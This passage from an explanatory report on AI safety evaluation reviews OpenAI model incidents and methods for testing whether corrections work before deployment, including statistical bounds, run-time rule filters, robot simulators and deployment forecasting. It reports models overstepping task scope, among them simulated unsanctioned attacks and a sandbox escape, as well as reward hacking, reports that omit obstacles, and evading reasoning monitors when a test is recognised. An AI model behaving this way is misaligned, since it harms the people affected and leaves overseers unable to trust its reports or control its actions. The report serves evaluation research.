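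OpenAI acted much earlier than it had with GPT-4o, which it released in 2025 despite doubts from a few testers. When evaluations measured failures in GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, OpenAI withheld the model, but it hadn't corrected it and didn't yet know what had gone wrong. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still intended to investigate the cause. The article also reports that the model had become less likely to abandon a difficult task, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as hard to get right. A reward that favors finished tasks and penalizes overstepping too lightly would produce this combination, and a change in the training data might too. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation, and it hasn't said whether a learned classifier scored the two evaluations.

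Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor had the same problem. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, before that model's release in early September. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected a simulation, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour.

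Stopping a release also does not prevent harm inside the company, as Hugging Face's experience showed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally (*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*).

### How often current models hack

Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. If a detector misses hacks, evaluators will therefore overestimate the model's ability as well as its honesty.

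Outside testers have begun to publish reward hacking rates for many models at once. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports figures from Gray Swan, a startup that measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
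| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says that it pays for these assessments itself and controls the conclusions, which makes them more independent than a developer's own tests. The rates vary so widely that something in how the companies build their models must matter a great deal. The companies use different data, rewards and detectors, so the rates aren't enough to identify what it is.

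OpenAI now runs a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which an agent working on ExploitGym is tempted to go outside its task. The Insider reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, overstepped its limits in under 1% of cases, compared with about 5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1%, so incompetence doesn't explain why it overstepped less. This is encouraging, but it concerns a failure that OpenAI knew about and had strong reason to train against. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a similar test, unintended messages between agents, and a simulation of internal coding work meant to forecast misbehaviour.

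OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, and the blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Inaccurate reporting had been one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently still not solved the problem.

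GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the low hacking rates harder to interpret. A model that recognised nine in ten tests, behaved well in those and hacked in 8% of the rest would also have a measured rate of 0.8%. Thezvi expects that monitoring a model's reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, but concedes that a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues more broadly that figures from routine tasks can't support general claims about a model's alignment.

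### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

For the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, a convincing safety case would have needed to show at least that the training tasks were solvable, that the grader didn't reward break-ins, and that the sandbox contained the agents. By the end of May, agents had failed on impossible tasks and got out onto the internet. A reviewer who knew this would have had good grounds to stop the run. But the facts were spread across training logs and one internal team, and people who hadn't heard about them might have written a safety case that looked sound.

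### Which faults become public

None of these cases has a comparison group. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its network, monitoring, training and rules for responding to alarms within a few weeks. If no similar break-in follows, nobody will be able to tell how much a learned classifier contributed to preventing one.

Most of the facts come from the company whose conduct is in question. Wijk and colleagues are the main exception. They report that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises, that OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, and that they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting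 investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

A bigger difficulty is that a fault usually has to get quite far before the public hears of it. Users noticed the GPT-4o fault, Hugging Face detected the break-in, and GPT-6.1 Astra was weeks from its planned release. A hack that a classifier catches on the second day of training normally leaves no public trace, and neither does one that nobody notices. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it gives no count. The known cases can't be used to estimate one, since they would look much the same whether OpenAI's detectors had stopped ninety-nine hacks for every one that got through or only one. Rai reports that OpenAI was also reviewing what its newer models had done during earlier tests and expected that it might find more incidents.

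## Tests that a correction took effect before deployment

When no accident follows a correction, the correction may have worked. But the fault may also have been rarer than the developer thought, or something else may have changed at the same time, and the incidents at OpenAI never settled which. A developer who says that a correction took effect before deployment is making four claims, and each needs its own test:

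1. Somebody found the fault and recorded the date before the system's first real use.
2. The corrected model judges fresh hazards correctly, and not only the ones the developer used to retrain it.
3. The policy behaves differently from an otherwise identical policy without the correction.
4. The failure rate in first real use matches the rate the developer predicted.

### What each test leaves open

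The developer of the cleaning robot in Section 1 might notice before sale that the robot dumps dirt behind the sofa, then log the date and retrain the classifier. The log would show only when this happened. Even if the retrained classifier flags every dump behind the sofa, it may still miss one under the stairs, so the developer has to test it on hiding places that weren't used in the retraining.

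A classifier that passes this test may still not change the robot's behaviour, for example because the penalty is smaller than the reward for dumping. If the robot does dump less, the cause might be longer training rather than the correction. To rule that out, the developer needs a second robot with the same training but no correction. The unenforced patches in the corridor experiment were a control of this kind, but both groups of robots ran only in simulation.

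A correct forecast isn't enough to show that the correction took effect either. Suppose the developer predicts two dumps per 1,000 cleaning rounds, and customers' robots dump at that rate. The uncorrected robot might have dumped just as often.

### How much a clean record proves

Most safety tests end with a count of failures, and developers hope that the count is zero. If a policy fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

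p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, the policy would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The DROPJ driving experiment tested each method's best model on ten episodes, but a model that fails on a quarter of drives could still complete ten without a failure. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures.

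How low the bound on the failure rate must be depends on how much people will use the system. A robot that passed 300 trials could still fail once in 100 rounds, which at 50 rounds a day is one failure every two days.

The trials also have to be independent. If the developer runs 30 trials in each of ten offices, and the danger is an open stairwell that only some offices have, the 300 trials contain only ten independent chances to encounter one. The bound is then closer to 26% than to 1%. The bound also rises if the judge overlooks failures. For a judge who notices only 80% of them, it goes from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 trials.

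Looking for unknown kinds of failure takes more data than counting a known kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed their audit would notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, finding nothing rules out any new kind more common than about 29 per million conversations. The simple 3/n formula would have given 4 per million.

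### When the bound no longer applies

The formula's bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a robot drives near stairs in 1% of its test trials and falls in half of those. Its failure rate is 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a fall. If it does, the developer reports that the failure rate is below 1%, which is true under the test conditions. But if the robot is then deployed in a building where it drives near stairs in 20% of its rounds, it will fall in 10% of all rounds. The robot hasn't changed, but few of the 300 trials tested it near stairs.

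A change to the policy has the same effect. If the developer trains the robot further after the test, the clean record applies only to the policy as it was before that training.

The bound also fails to hold when the test cases were used to make the correction. At the extreme, a classifier could memorise 300 hazards and pass all 300 tests without recognising any others. Choosing policies by their test results causes a subtler version of the same problem. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials. If a developer builds 20 such policies, tests each on 300 new trials and keeps any that passes, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and its test record will be the same as that of a policy that passed on the first attempt.

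Several experiments in earlier sections had this weakness. Reddy, Rahtz and their colleagues chose their settings by running agents in the test environment, so the accident rates they measured there are probably somewhat too low.

### Tests that can refuse to return a policy

One way to keep the test separate is to build the separation into the training algorithm. Thomas and others proposed this in 2019 as the Seldonian framework, a class of algorithms that must satisfy a safety or fairness constraint with a stated probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu and others) applies it to language models. The procedure has four steps:

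1. It splits the data into a selection set and a safety set.
2. It chooses a candidate model using only the selection set.
3. It uses the safety set to compute an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

An invented example shows how the amount of data matters. Suppose that safe responses have negative costs, that the average cost must not exceed zero, and that a candidate's responses average −0.3 with a standard deviation of 2. For a reasonably large sample, the 95% upper bound is roughly

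−0.3 + 1.645 × 2/√n

For the same candidate model, the bound is 0.03 with 100 responses, so the algorithm returns nothing. With 400 responses, the bound is −0.14, so the algorithm returns the model. When the algorithm returns nothing, the model may be unsafe, or the developer may not have collected enough data to tell.

This adds the guarantee that Safe RLHF lacks, although the limit still applies only to the average cost. It doesn't correct errors in the costs. If a learned model supplies the costs and scores a harmful response as safe, more data reduces the uncertainty in the estimated average but leaves that error in place.

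A developer can also undo the protection by testing more candidates after one fails. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and the outcomes are independent, ten attempts give a 40% chance that at least one passes. Each new attempt needs either a fresh safety set or a stricter δ.

### Replaying a rule over old logs

Developers can sometimes test a constraint without running the agent. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the failures of language-model agents into run-time filters. A language model reads logs of failed and successful attempts at a task, then fills in a rule from a fixed menu, such as "do A before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing". Ordinary code blocks any action that breaks the rule.

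The code always gives the same verdict on the same history, so running it over old logs shows exactly which actions it would have blocked. MetaAct accepts a proposed rule set only if it meets three conditions:

- It blocks something in at least 30% of the failed attempts.
- It blocks at most 15% of the actions that had an effect, counted over successful attempts and the better failed ones.
- It blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful attempts.

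If a rule set fails, the language model receives the actions that the rules wrongly blocked or missed and tries again, for up to three rounds. The logs had to include successful attempts. In an early trial that used only failed ones, the proposed rules wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful attempts.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on held-out logs from ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The share of effective actions that a rule set blocked in the replay predicted which rules would do harm, with an AUROC of 0.966. The rate of catastrophic blocking was 10.0% among rejected rules and 0.2% among accepted ones. The rates for harmful blocking, the less severe of the paper's two grades of harm, were 23.1% and 6.5%.

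Those figures compare rejected rules with accepted ones, so they don't show that the check reduced catastrophic blocking from 10.0% to 0.2%. An ablation in the paper comes closer to measuring the reduction, because it compares using the check with accepting every rule.

| | Task types with a rule | Harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule accepted | 23 | 26.1% | 8.7% |
| Replay check | 16 | 18.8% | 0% |

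The percentages match six harmful and two catastrophic cases out of 23 without the check, and three harmful and no catastrophic cases out of 16 with it. So the check stopped both catastrophic cases but only half of the harmful ones. This is encouraging, but it is based on two catastrophic cases, and the upper bound on the catastrophic rate with the check is 17%, well above the 8.7% observed without it.

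A replay also covers only the situations in the logs. When a running filter blocks an action, the agent has to do something else, which may lead to situations that the logs don't contain.

### The same rule as advice and as a filter

MetaAct also has a good test of whether the correction caused the change in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues gave one group of agents the lessons as text in the prompt, and enforced the lessons as filters for another group. Both groups had the same evidence, language model and tasks. The table gives the share of attempts with at least one violation.

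| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The agents given the rule as text knew what to do and would have passed a test of that knowledge, but they broke the rule about as often as agents that had never seen it.

The count of zero violations is limited evidence that the filter worked, because Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same code that blocked them. A badly written filter would also score near zero on its own test. The ScienceWorld figure covers only the rules about which object to examine first, and a count with all the rules found 78 violations in the filtered runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute these to a rule against repetition that was the same in every group. The task scores are better evidence because the filter's code doesn't calculate them. They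 rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop with the filter, while supplying the same rules as text changed the ScienceWorld score by −0.15.

In another experiment, the agent started with no rules and learned them over 100 WebShop sessions. It broke the rules in 13% of sessions, compared with 31% for an agent that didn't learn. But each new rule came after the agent had failed, so in a real shop those corrections would have come after deployment.

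### What a wrong constraint costs

A filter that blocks everything never misses a hazard, so a safety test also has to count the good actions it blocks. Let h be the share of actions that are hazardous, m the share of hazards that the filter misses and f the share of harmless actions that it blocks. If a missed hazard costs M and a wrong block costs F, the average cost per action is

h·m·M + (1 − h)·f·F

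Suppose a wrong block does 1 unit of harm and a hazardous action does 1,000, and the filter misses 10% of hazardous actions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is hazardous, the filter lowers the average harm per action from 1.0 to 0.15. If only one in 100,000 is hazardous, the filter raises the average from 0.01 to 0.051. A filter that reduces harm in testing can therefore increase it in deployment just because hazardous actions are rarer there.

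The harm from wrongly blocking an action depends on what the agent can do next. When MetaAct's filter blocked an action, it gave the agent the exact rule and two more tries. Agents then found an allowed action 88% of the time in WebShop but only 35% of the time in ScienceWorld. A robot that can't find an allowed action may be dangerous, for instance if the filter blocks it from backing away from a person.

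Combining constraints can also make a filter block more actions. When Zhao and colleagues combined rules written for different tasks, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 51% where the rules overlapped. In more than a third of those attempts, the filter blocked most of what the agent tried to do. Each rule had passed its own check, so a developer has to retest the whole set after adding a rule.

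Results for AgentSpec, an earlier system of run-time rules, show why a violation count should be accompanied by a measure of useful work. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, agents using AgentSpec completed none of the 100 WebShop tasks, while agents without rules completed 18.

### Predictions checked on real robots

With robots, researchers can compare predictions with outcomes directly by testing a policy in simulation and then setting up the same scene on a table. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 as a world model. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it could predict video from camera images and planned arm movements. They then ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks in generated video. People scored each eight-second clip, and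 the researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

The video model ranked the policies well but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. Choromanski and colleagues measure ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all policies. For example, suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the model predicts 40%, 20% and 30%. The model swaps the last two, whose real success rates differ by 0.1, so the measure is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07.

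The researchers also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar backgrounds, toys and objects, then built matching scenes. For the best policy, the ranking error across these changes was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. These results are good enough for choosing which weakness to work on, but they don't show how often the robot will fail, and the study gives no average error in the success rates. The correlation is also a rough estimate because it is based on only a handful of conditions.

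In their safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing a hazard and watched what the policy did in the video. When told to quickly grab a red block, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. When they rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

A developer could have found both faults this way before the robot met a person. The published examples don't show how many hazards the video model misses, because measuring that would require hardware trials of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely. The model also has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and many accidents depend on such contact. It sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere.

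Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted a policy's success rate under changed conditions without simulating any movement. They edited the first camera image of an attempt, for instance by changing the lighting or adding a person near the table. They then measured how far the policy's internal representation of the edited image lay from those of its training images, and counted the image as an anomaly if the distance exceeded a threshold. The predicted success rate was 1 minus the share of anomalies. They set the threshold so that this formula gave the correct success rate under normal conditions.

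Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies under twelve changed conditions, with at least 20 hardware trials each. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. They say noise from so few trials would produce errors of roughly this size. That is plausible for the first policy. But with 20 trials, noise would make a perfect prediction appear off by at most about 0.09 on average, so the second policy's error must come partly from the predictions themselves.

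The predictions were still useful. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt the first policy more than having a person stand close by. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person had little effect. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the worst performance, and retrained the policy. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

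This fault was found and corrected before deployment, and the change in behaviour was measured. However, the corrected policy was compared with the original, not with one trained on the same amount of extra data from randomly chosen conditions. Success also rose two- to fivefold under lighting and backgrounds that the new data didn't include, so part of the gain may have come from more varied data of any kind. The method can't find faults caused by conditions that don't show in an image, such as an object being heavier than it looks.

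### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model may answer billions of queries a day, while a safety test contains hundreds or thousands. A test that finds no failures can't rule them out at that scale, but it can still help estimate the risk, because some queries came closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each query, the probability that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test to the riskiest query in a much larger set.

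The extrapolation relies on −ln p for the riskiest query shrinking by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 10 queries has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest of 100 has p = 0.001. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 3.89, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries is forecast to cause a failure about one time in 50, even though the test of 100 queries would probably have contained no failure. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

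The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are worse for safety because they falsely reassure developers.

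Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. The "deployment" was a larger sample of generated queries from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the kind of query, and real attackers adapt to what the model refuses.

### Forecasts from real conversations

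Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave in its first weeks of deployment, and compared the forecasts with real use. They took recent conversations with the current model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next answer, and a grading model labelled any misbehaviour. The forecast was the share of answers labelled as misbehaviour.

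Over three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale and were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
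| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is a reward hack in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It had the largest forecasting error, turning out 21 times more common than forecast. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong. A developer who had tried to correct the hack would have concluded from the forecast that its rate had fallen sixfold, when it was about to triple.

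Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the live product, and they say they have since dealt with this. To measure the environment's effect separately, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Those conversations were only available after release, so developers can't use this check before releasing a new model.

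The forecasts were also no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model (p = 0.66). They did better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Developers most need to know about those behaviours, but nobody can identify them in advance.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts couldn't have been fitted to the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release. The March forecasts weren't significantly better than either of the two alternatives the team had chosen for comparison.

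Tests that simulate real conversations are harder to recognise as tests than purpose-built ones. A detector asked to tell tests from real use classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have far fewer cues to use. Simulation is still likely to miss rare but disastrous failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones.

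Outside evaluators can't easily repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, they generally can't see private user conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

These four comparisons test how well someone can predict a finished policy's behaviour, whatever caused it, so none of them isolates the effect of a correction.

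### A study that would test all four claims

A company that plans to put cleaning robots in offices could run such a study. An independent group would plant hazards in the simulator without telling the company or its labellers what they are, and would keep a second set of different hazards sealed. The company would search for faults, correct the reward, and register the date of each discovery. It would then freeze the correction before any robot had worked in a real office.

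The independent group would next open the sealed collection and run the corrected classifier on it once. For each kind of hazard, 300 varied cases with no misses would put the missed-hazard rate below 1%. The collection should also include harmless cases, some of them unfamiliar, to measure how much legitimate cleaning the classifier would block. If the company changed the classifier after seeing the results, it would need a new collection.

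To test whether the correction changes behaviour, the company would train ten pairs of robots. Both robots in a pair would have the same data, starting weights and amount of training, and both would run the classifier, but one would have its penalty weight set to zero. People who didn't know which robot was which would inspect the rooms and judge the results, since the classifier's own scores can't serve as evidence here. If the correction did nothing, the corrected robot would do better in all ten pairs in only about one study in 1,000.

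The company would then publish a predicted failure rate for the corrected robot before its first day of work. Suppose it predicts one failure in 1,000 rounds and watches the first 3,000. If the prediction is right, it should see about three failures, and the chance of seeing seven or more is about 3%. If the true rate were three times the prediction, that chance would be about 79%. Smaller errors would take more rounds to detect.

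The uncorrected robot shouldn't work in a real office if its failures could hurt someone. The company could instead feed it the corrected robot's camera images and record the actions it would have taken. This shows where the two robots would act differently, but not what the uncorrected robot's actions would have led to, because the later images result from the corrected robot's actions. For minor failures such as hidden dirt, the company could run both robots with customers who know about the test and have agreed to it.

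The design works only for failures that happen often enough to count and are mild enough that a few are tolerable. If the robot were predicted to fall down the stairs onto somebody once in a million rounds, the company would need about three million rounds without such a fall to confirm that rate. It would have to count near misses instead, such as rounds in which the robot stopped within a few centimetres of the top step, and assume that falls become rarer as near misses do.
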